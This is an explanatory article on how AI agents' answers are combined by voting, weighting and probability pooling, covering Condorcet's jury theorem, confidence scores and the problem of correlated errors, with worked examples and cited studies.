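# Voting and consensus among AI agents, and what happens when their errors are correlated

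## Why several AI agents are asked to vote

Voting among AI agents turns several answers into one. A person or a program puts the same question to each agent and combines the answers by a fixed rule, the simplest being to count them. An *agent* here is one AI model, or one run of a model with its own prompt and role, that gives its own answer. For example, three copies of one chatbot count as three agents if each separately reads a contract and reports whether it contains a penalty clause. The practice borrows from juries, second medical opinions and elections, and much of its theory is older than computers.

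Voting is useful in practice because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, give inconsistent answers. A model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Models from different companies also disagree with each other. If the wrong answers differ from one another while the right answers agree, choosing the most common answer should filter out many of the mistakes.

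### One model, several models, panels of judges

The simplest arrangement uses a single model many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The usual practice at the time was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces one answer. Wang and colleagues first showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. They then randomly sampled a set of outputs and chose the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it.

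In one test question, a cyclist rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the sampled outputs reached the correct answer of 25 in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method is based on the hypothesis that correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

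On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples brought most of the improvement. Random variation in the reasoning seems to have mattered more than variation in the prompt. With LaMDA-137B, Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples 40 times and took a greedy answer each time. Voting over those answers reached 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 random samples and 17.1% for a single greedy answer. All these models are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three classifiers to sort the speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers run on the same model with differently prepared inputs, and their majority is right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three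 alone.

A *majority vote* chooses the answer that more than half of the agents give, so "yes" wins if three of five agents choose it. A *plurality vote* chooses the answer with more votes than any other, even if that is less than half. If five runs on Henry's ride return 25, 25, 40, 35 and 5, then 25 wins with two votes. Self-consistency uses the plurality rule, although Wang and colleagues call it a majority vote. The two rules give the same result when there are two possible answers and an odd number of voters.

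The share of samples that gave the winning answer can also stand in for an agent's stated confidence. An agent's *confidence* is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, as when it answers "25 miles" and adds "90%". *Calibration* is how closely such estimates match the agent's actual accuracy. An agent that attaches 90% to a hundred answers is well calibrated if ninety of them are right and overconfident if only seventy are. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the samples tracked accuracy closely, so a narrow win was a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

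Polling different models once each is the obvious next step, since a second model may know what the first does not. The results are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on its legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. However, a user can only pick the best model if they know in advance which one it is.

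Model Council, a mode of the Researcher agent in Microsoft Copilot, is a commercial example. According to Microsoft, it runs a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic on the same question at the same time, and keeps both full reports. Microsoft says in its launch post that a separate judge model then summarises where the two agree and where they diverge. The mode is open to customers in an early-access programme. It does not count votes, and two conflicting reports would not produce a majority, so the user decides how much weight to give any agreement.

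Models also vote on each other's work. Developers need to grade far more text than people can read, so they use a language model as a judge, but a single judge may favour output from its own family of models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed the single judge, showed less of this bias and cost less than a seventh as much. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records with four scores for each, which required more than 10,000 gradings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored every output separately, without being told which model had produced it, and the final score was the mean of the three. The models' scores generally agreed well with 300 scores from human experts,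 though the models were consistently stricter. Fixed panels of models now also do jobs such as fact checking and code review, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

### Condorcet's jury theorem

People who use such panels hope that models from different providers make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces that hope to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet considered a choice between two alternatives, like a jury's choice between guilty and innocent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) spells out the assumptions. Exactly one of the two answers is correct, and every voter picks one answer. All voters have the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. They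 vote independently, uninfluenced by each other or by any outside factor. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows without limit.

For an odd number n of voters, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%, where the 3 counts the ways to choose which voter is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 78.4%. This rises to 83.7% with five such voters and 90.1% with nine.

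| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Adding two voters to a group of three can change the outcome only if the original three split two to one. With p at 0.7, the group is wrong by one vote 18.9% of the time. Two correct new voters (49%) then reverse the result, which raises accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. The group is right by one vote 44.1% of the time, and two mistaken new voters (9%) then reverse the result, which lowers accuracy by 4.0 points. Overall, accuracy rises by 5.3 points, from 78.4% to 83.7%. In general, the gain is larger than the loss exactly when p is above one half.

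By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time, as the last two rows of the table show. Nine voters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 9.9% of the time, and a single voter is more accurate than any larger jury of such voters.

This reversal matters even for good models, because a model's average accuracy hides large differences between questions. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 85% of the time on seven out of ten, but only 35% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is 70%. Taking a majority vote over nine samples per question raises this to about 75%, rather than the 90% expected if the model were right 70% of the time on every question. As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on the seven and wrong on the three,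 so overall accuracy falls back towards 70%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with repeated sampling, accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right.

The tally also doesn't show which case applies. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a given split is as likely when each sample is right 70% of the time as when each is right 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that vote shares track accuracy across a whole set of questions, but this doesn't help on a particular question where the model is systematically wrong.

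Advisers can disagree often even when their majority is almost always right. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. A narrow margin is still a reason for less confidence. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8–6.

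Designers cite the theorem to justify having agents vote. GenLayer, a network in which validators running different AI models vote on whether to accept transactions, bases its consensus procedure on the theorem. Its documentation states that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than any individual. That summary omits the conditions that each reasoner be right more often than wrong and that all be equally accurate. When accuracy differs, the best individual can beat the group, as the best model did on Colombian law.

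### The assumption in doubt

Some of Condorcet's assumptions can be relaxed without much harm. *Jury Theorems*, a survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes an extension by List and Goodin to more than two options. Each voter then only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, so a 40% chance of being right can suffice if each of three wrong options has a 20% chance of being chosen. Voters also don't have to be equally accurate. If their average accuracy settles above one half as the group grows, very large groups are still almost certain to be right, although adding one weak voter may lower the accuracy of a small group. Anyone who has questions with known answers can test whether a model beats chance on them.

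Independence is harder to secure. Two competent agents will often agree because both are right, and such agreement is harmless. In its modern form, the theorem requires *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true answer is known, one agent's vote doesn't help predict another's. If a contract has no penalty clause, learning that one agent wrongly reported one should not make it more likely that the next agent will too. The usual violation is *error correlation*, which measures how much more often two agents are wrong on the same questions than their separate error rates would predict. Two agents that each err on 20% of questions would both err on 4% of them if their errors were independent. If they both err on 15%, their errors are strongly correlated.

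Keeping the agents apart does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes still influence the votes of people who never communicate, such as the same misleading witness, training in the same method, or a noisy room. One voter's error is a sign that the shared circumstances were bad, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

One could try to restore independence by holding every common cause fixed, including the question and its evidence. Repeated sampling comes close, since separate runs of the same model on the same prompt are independent draws. But each voter must then be better than chance on that particular question, and the model is not better than chance on the three hard questions in the example above. Defining the problem more narrowly makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible, which Dietrich and Spiekermann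 call the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

When AI models are judged across a range of questions, the doubtful assumption is that their errors are independent. Runs of the same model share all its blind spots, and models from different companies may share training data or derive from the same earlier model.

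## Weighting votes by accuracy and confidence

An equal vote counts every agent the same, regardless of accuracy. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, the two weaker agents outvote the stronger one whenever they agree on a different answer. In a *weighted vote*, each agent's vote has a weight, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The weight may reflect the agent's accuracy on past questions or its confidence in its current answer.

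### The log-odds weight

When the agents' errors are independent, the best weights follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the answer is either yes or no, both are equally likely at the start, and agent i is right with probability pᵢ whichever is true. A vote for yes from this agent is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the truth is yes as if the truth is no. A yes from a 90% agent therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and a yes from a 60% agent multiplies them by 1.5. A vote for no divides the odds by the same factor. With conditionally independent agents, the factors simply multiply:

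$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\ \text{votes yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \prod_{j\ \text{votes no}}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each agent then adds

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

to the total of the answer it chose, and the answer with the larger total is the more probable one. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. The number wᵢ is the agent's *log-odds weight*. It is zero for an agent that is right half the time, and negative for a worse one, whose vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

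In the example above, the strong agent's weight is 2.20 and each weak agent's is 0.41. If both weak agents disagree with the strong one, their combined weight is only 0.81, so the strong agent wins. This is the right decision, because the odds in its favour are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for an equal vote.

That 90% is no better than the strong agent achieves alone. With three agents of positive weight, a weighted vote either follows the strongest agent every time or gives the same result as an equal vote. In larger groups, the strongest agent can have extra influence without deciding every vote. Suppose three agents with an accuracy of 70% join one with an accuracy of 90%. Their weights are 0.85 each, so they overrule the strong agent only when all three agree against it. The weighted vote is then right 91.0% of the time, compared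 with 90% for the strong agent alone and 84.7% for an equal vote with random tie-breaking. Most of the improvement over the equal vote comes from limiting the weak agents' influence.

The accuracies are usually estimated from a test with known answers. If the test is short, the estimates can be badly wrong for agents with high scores. An agent that gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 100% and thus an infinite weight, so it is sensible to pull such estimates towards the average.

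### More than two answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give the version for K possible answers, which they call Optimal Weight:

$$w_i=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With K possible answers, K − 1 are wrong. If an agent is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, it gives each with probability (1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1), and dividing pᵢ by this gives the expression inside the logarithm. With two answers, the formula reduces to the log-odds weight. With four, an agent that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 0.69, which is positive because the agent does better than the 25% expected from guessing.

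Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because two agents are less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. With four options, the 90% agent still outweighs two agreeing 60% agents, by 3.30 to 3.01. The two sides tie at five options, and with more than five the two weaker agents win. With ten options, they win by 5.21 to 4.39.

This reasoning requires the wrong answers to be equally likely. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options so that each letter is equally likely to be the wrong choice. However, two agents drawn to the same wrong answer still agree on it after the shuffle, and the formula treats their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right. The proof excludes this case by assuming conditional independence.

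Under that assumption, Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes is right more often than the weighted vote. If all the agents are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain plurality vote. Ai and colleagues also prove that the weighted vote is right more often than the group's most accurate member, unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, as it was for the group of three above.

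In their experiments, they set the weights without an answer key by estimating each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed with one another. One group combined GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4. For this group, weighting raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 72.2% to 73.7% on predicting which of two responses people prefer, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health phone programme. The gains varied more widely across all sixteen combinations of strong and weak models, reaching 14.2 percentage points.

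On MMLU, the weighted vote scored 0.6 points below the best model, which doesn't fit the theory. GPT-4o scored about 91% and Qwen2.5-14B about 89%, which correspond to weights of 3.41 and 3.19. No model's weight comes close to the combined weight of the other three, so the vote should have beaten the best model. Imprecise weights may have contributed, but correlated errors would produce the same shortfall.

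### Where confidence in a single answer comes from

An accuracy weight stays the same from one question to the next, although a model may know one subject well and another badly. A confidence score attached to each answer could capture the difference. There are several ways to obtain one:

- The model states a number, for example from 0 to 100, after its answer.
- Software reads the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens, or text fragments, that it wrote.
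- In a method known as P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is right, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token for "right".
- A *probe*, a small network trained for the purpose, reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right.
- A second model reviews the answer. In *VecCISC* (2026), a critic model reads both the answer and the reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 1.

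A model's stated confidence often differs from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across individual questions in eight classification tasks, the average correlation was only 0.135. Models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tended to state higher confidence than the untuned versions and were worse calibrated. Users of commercial models commonly see only the stated confidence, and they can't treat it as a measure of the token probabilities.

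If a confidence score were a well-calibrated probability and the errors were independent, the score could replace pᵢ in the log-odds formula. Many published algorithms add the scores instead. This changes the result in the opening example, where two answers at 0.6 total 1.2 and beat one answer at 0.9. Adding raw scores wastes information when the scores are good, but it limits the damage from bad scores because it stays closer to an equal vote. On the log-odds scale, a score of 0.99 counts about eleven times as much as a score of 0.6.

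### Weighting repeated runs of one model

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, added confidence to the self-consistency method. The model first writes its reasoning and answer as usual. A short prompt of about 20 tokens then asks it to rate that answer, which adds little to the cost because the reasoning itself runs to hundreds of tokens. Finally, the program converts the scores c₁ to cₘ into weights that sum to one, and adds up the weights behind each answer:

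$$\tilde c_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}}$$

The setting T controls how much confidence matters relative to the number of votes. Suppose one run gives the answer 25 with a confidence score of 0.9, and two runs give 40 with scores of 0.6. At T = 1, 40 wins because its two votes together weigh about one and a half times as much as the vote for 25. At T = 0.2, 25 wins because its vote weighs more than twice as much as the two votes for 40 combined. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model using a tenth of the questions.

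In tests of nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, ten runs weighted by their P(True) scores were as accurate on average as 18.6 unweighted runs. The gain for the same number of runs was modest. With ten runs, weighting gave 1.1% higher accuracy in relative terms than equal weighting did, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%.

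The best-calibrated score was the least useful. To explain this, Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. Its confidence score is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't change the outcome of any vote, because all the answers to a given question have the same weight and the most frequent one still wins. To improve a vote, scores must differ between right and wrong answers to the same question, not just between easy and hard questions.

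Taubenfeld and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right answer had the higher confidence score. This measure correctly ranked the four kinds of score by their usefulness in voting, while calibration error did not.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Right answer scores higher | Unweighted runs needed to match ten weighted runs |
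|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Even P(True) picks out the right answer in fewer than two pairs out of three.

DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Think with Confidence*, takes its score from the token probabilities and needs no extra prompt. At each position i in the text, it takes the k most probable tokens and averages the logarithms of their probabilities, with the sign reversed:

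$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. An average over the whole text can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so Fu and colleagues also tried averaging over only the least confident passages or only the last 2,048 tokens. They then weighted the runs by their scores, either using all of them or keeping only the most confident ones.

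Weighting alone did almost nothing. Fu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and benchmark with 512 runs per question, and weighting by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. Discarding runs had a much larger effect, as these results from two mathematics competitions show:

| Model | Competition | Equal vote | Weighted by average confidence | Most confident 10%, judged by last 2,048 tokens |
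|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and some of these differences amount to a single problem. In the last row, GPT-OSS-120B lost four points when only its most confident runs voted, and Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers. Keeping the most confident 90% of runs instead left the accuracy at 92.9%. A clearer benefit of DeepConf is that it saves tokens, with a version that abandons a run as soon as its confidence drops using up to 84.7% fewer.

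*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, was less favourable to all these scores. It tested five newer reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 and Ministral 3, on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same problem. Chance would give 50%. Stated confidence ranged from 44% to 61% across the 20 combinations of model and problem set. The DeepConf score based on the end of the text reached 76% in one case, but for Ministral 3 it was between 35% and 42% on all four sets. Ministral 3's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones, so weighting by this score shifts the vote towards wrong answers.

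Iwase and colleagues propose a test of stability instead. They cut each run off after three quarters of its text, let the model write the rest again and check whether the same answer comes back. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers to olympiad science problems but only 22.3% of its wrong ones. In the version they used for their main comparison, an answer that appears both times counts eight times as much as one that appears once. For a question with two possible answers, they prove that a weighted vote over enough runs finds the right one if its share of the original runs exceeds

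$$\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. At the rates above, the threshold would be about 25% rather than the 50% that an equal vote needs.

This score was the best predictor in 15 of the 20 combinations. The weighted vote typically matched the equal vote's final accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the rewritten text. But a mistake the model makes consistently also passes the test. On the AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 95.5% of its right ones.

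### Weighting different models

Calibration matters more when the votes come from different models, because a score of 90 may mean something different for each of them. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time but always states 99% confidence. The log-odds formula gives it a weight of 4.60 instead of the 0.41 that its accuracy warrants, so it outweighs two well-calibrated agents that state 90%, whose combined weight is 4.39.

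Chen, Saha and Bansal's *ReConcile* (2023) was an early attempt to combine the stated confidences of models from different companies, using ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. The models discussed each question, seeing one another's confidence, and then voted. Chen and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, which they rescaled with the same fixed function for all seven tasks. They report that the weighted vote worked only slightly better than an equal vote.

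A fixed function can't correct one model's overconfidence without distorting another's accurate scores. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) learns a separate correction for each model while the system is running. It divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into three equal bands. For each model and band, the program keeps running averages of stated confidence and actual accuracy, giving recent answers more weight. It divides the average accuracy by the average confidence and multiplies new scores in that band by the result. A model that states 0.90 on average but is right 60% of the time gets a factor of 0.67, so its next 0.90 counts as 0.60. When a band has few answers, the program relies more on the model's overall ratio. The program uses the corrected scores directly as vote weights.

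Armstrong tried this with 18 models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, GLM and Llama. On BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks, the models that stated the highest confidence on average tended to be the least accurate, with a correlation of −0.69. When exactly one of two models solved a task, the model with the higher uncorrected score was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The correction raised this to 63%.

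The final choice of program also improved, from 13.9% correct to 27.9% on BigCodeBench and from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, a set of easier programming tasks. On a third set, HumanEval, the difference was too small to be conclusive. These gains are relative to voting with uncorrected confidence, so they don't show how much better the method is than an equal vote. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was virtually identical, so the uncorrected vote on BigCodeBench ended in a tie for first place on 78.5% of tasks, and a fixed order of model names decided the winner. With random tie-breaking, the gain on BigCodeBench is 12.8 percentage points rather than 14.0.

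The method also requires knowing which answers were right. This is feasible for code, since a program can run the tests on every candidate. In many other settings, someone checks only the answer that the system chose. When Armstrong restricted feedback to the model with the highest corrected confidence, calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 percentage points because the other models' records went out of date.

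Another option is to weight models by their record in each subject instead of their stated confidence. In *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a committee of models grades each agent's past answers, and a further model uses the average grades to write the final answer. On a set of science questions, the combined answer earned a higher grade than any single agent in eight of nine subjects. The exception was biology, where it earned 47.6 and the best agent earned 51.6. The final model weights the agents by its own judgement, with no fixed formula, and the grades reflect any blind spots that the graders share with the agents.

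### Training a model to give useful scores

All these methods take the model's behaviour as given. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers rewards a right answer equally whether the model was confident or guessing. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for useful confidence, in a method called reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM).

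During training, the program stops the model at several points in its reasoning and makes it answer immediately, several times over. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe reads the model's internal state at the same points and learns to predict that share. The model's reward is then

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,(\bar C_{\text{promising}}-\bar C_{\text{unpromising}})$$

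The first term is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bracket is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right, minus its average at the other points. The number λ sets how much this difference counts. The reward only requires the probe to give higher scores to the better stretches of reasoning, so the scores don't have to be exact probabilities.

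Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way and compared equal and weighted votes over its answers. Weighting raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. With standard training on right answers alone, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.3%. With a rival method, RLCR, which rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right, weighting lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. This fits the earlier finding that better calibration need not help a vote, although RLCR's scores were poorly calibrated in these tests.

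### When copies count as separate evidence

Weighting votes by accuracy can fail when the agents are not independent, even if the accuracy estimates are perfect. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, and four copies of another are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. The log-odds formula gives the strong agent a weight of 2.20 and each copy 0.85, so the copies outvote the strong agent 3.39 to 2.20 whenever they disagree with it.

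If the four were independent, this would be correct. When all four agreed against the strong agent, the odds would be more than 3 to 1 in their favour, and the group of five would be right 91.7% of the time. But the copies contribute only one opinion, with a weight of 0.85, so the odds in a disagreement are almost 4 to 1 in favour of the strong agent. The group always follows the copies, so it is right 70% of the time, 20 points below its best member. Better calibration doesn't help, because even if each copy's stated confidence of 70% is accurate, adding up the four statements still counts the same evidence four times.

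Real models are rarely exact copies, but they can share particular mistakes. Ai and colleagues collected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of their four strong models chose the same wrong option. An equal vote was right on 17.2% of these questions. Weights help when the models that did not share the mistake are the more accurate ones, but their weighted vote was still right on only 24.8%.

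Confidence scores would help here if they were lower for the mistakes models share than for correct answers. None of these experiments measures that directly. Armstrong compares two models' confidence only when one is right and the other wrong, which leaves out cases where both are wrong. The closest evidence comes from repeated runs of a single model. When Fu and colleagues kept only GPT-OSS-120B's highest-confidence runs on the HMMT problems, accuracy fell, so on at least some questions the runs that gave the same wrong answer also had the highest confidence.

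## Merging graded beliefs

Instead of voting, each agent can report a probability, and a program can merge the probabilities into one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares rules that average the probabilities with rules that multiply them.

### Averaging and multiplying

*Linear pooling* is the ordinary weighted average. If agent i reports probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the merged probability is

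$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

*Logarithmic pooling*, which Dietrich and List call geometric pooling, averages the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the agents' odds.

*Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the odds. If yes and no are equally likely at the start,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is the formula behind log-odds weights, with each agent's stated probability in place of its accuracy.

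Suppose two agents examine a contract and each reports a probability of 0.8 that it contains a penalty clause. Both kinds of average give 0.8. Multiplication gives 0.94, because each agent puts the odds at 4 to 1 and the product is 16 to 1. The rules also differ when the agents disagree:

| Reported probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
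| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 and 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

Linear pooling treats 0.99 and 0.999 as almost the same number, although the odds differ by a factor of ten. Logarithmic pooling gives much more influence to reports near 0 or 1. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example where this helps. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have almost ruled out two beds, but the linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

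The same sensitivity does harm when the extreme number is a mistake, which is a real risk with overconfident models. In the last row of the table, a single agent that wrongly reports 0.001 lowers the logarithmic pool to 0.06.

Multiplication also depends on the starting probability. In another of Neyman's examples, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool 31%. Multiplying the odds from a prior of 50% gives only 8%, because the forecasts of 10% and 25% then count as evidence against a hit. But if all the models started from a historical rate of 10%, the forecast of 10% adds no new evidence, while the forecasts of 25% and 70% multiply the starting odds by 3 and 21, which gives a probability of 87.5%. Anyone who multiplies the outputs of AI agents therefore needs to know what probability the agents would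 have given without any evidence, and this information usually hasn't been collected.

### Shared and separate evidence

The correct merged probability for the contract, 0.8 or 0.94, depends on what the agents read. If both relied on the same ambiguous sentence, the second report adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.8. If one read the contract and the other read the emails about it, and their errors are independent given the truth, it should be 0.94.

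Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the merged forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 3/4.

Plain multiplication would give 4/5 for different flips, which is too high. The flips are independent once the bias is known, but the experts are forecasting tomorrow's result. Even if that result were known, the bias would still be uncertain, so one flip would still help to predict the other. Multiplication requires conditional independence, which agents can lack even when they gather their evidence separately.

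A common compromise is to average first and then move the result away from the prior, which forecasters call *extremising*. The result should move further when the agents' evidence overlaps less. Neyman cites a finding by Satopää and colleagues that, with m forecasters, a weight of 2/m on each forecaster's log-odds worked well on real forecasts. For ten agents that all report 0.8, this gives 0.94, whereas full multiplication gives 0.999999. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) models what forecasters know and similarly concludes that their average needs less extremising when they share more information. In some cases the best forecast is closer to the prior than the average is.

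Dietrich and List connect the choice of rule to how beliefs should respond to new evidence, a result that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) builds on. Suppose two agents report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 that the contract has a penalty clause, and a letter is three times as likely to turn up if it does. If both agents read the letter, the logarithmic pool ends at 0.86 whether the program merges the reports before or after the agents update. The linear pool ends at 0.85 if the program merges first and 0.84 if the agents update first. If only one agent reads the letter, that agent's odds triple, and the merged odds should triple too, as they do under multiplication. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights raises the merged odds by a factor of only 1.7, because it averages the new evidence with the other agent's lack of it. Logarithmic pooling therefore suits information that all the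 agents have, and multiplication suits information that each has privately.

Averaging is therefore the safer default for several runs of one model on one prompt. Multiplying is justified only with a specific reason, such as the agents having searched different archives.

### Recording the amount of evidence

A probability of 0.8 may come from ten observations or ten thousand, and one contrary observation should lower it much more in the first case. Pei Wang (2011) argues that a single number lacks the information needed to revise it, so a belief open to new evidence needs at least two numbers.

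Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, stores this information in an *opinion*. An opinion on a claim has a share b for it, a share d against it and an undecided share u, which add up to one, together with a prior probability a. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, compute the shares from r supporting and s opposing observations:

$$(b,d,u)=\frac{(r,\;s,\;W)}{r+s+W}$$

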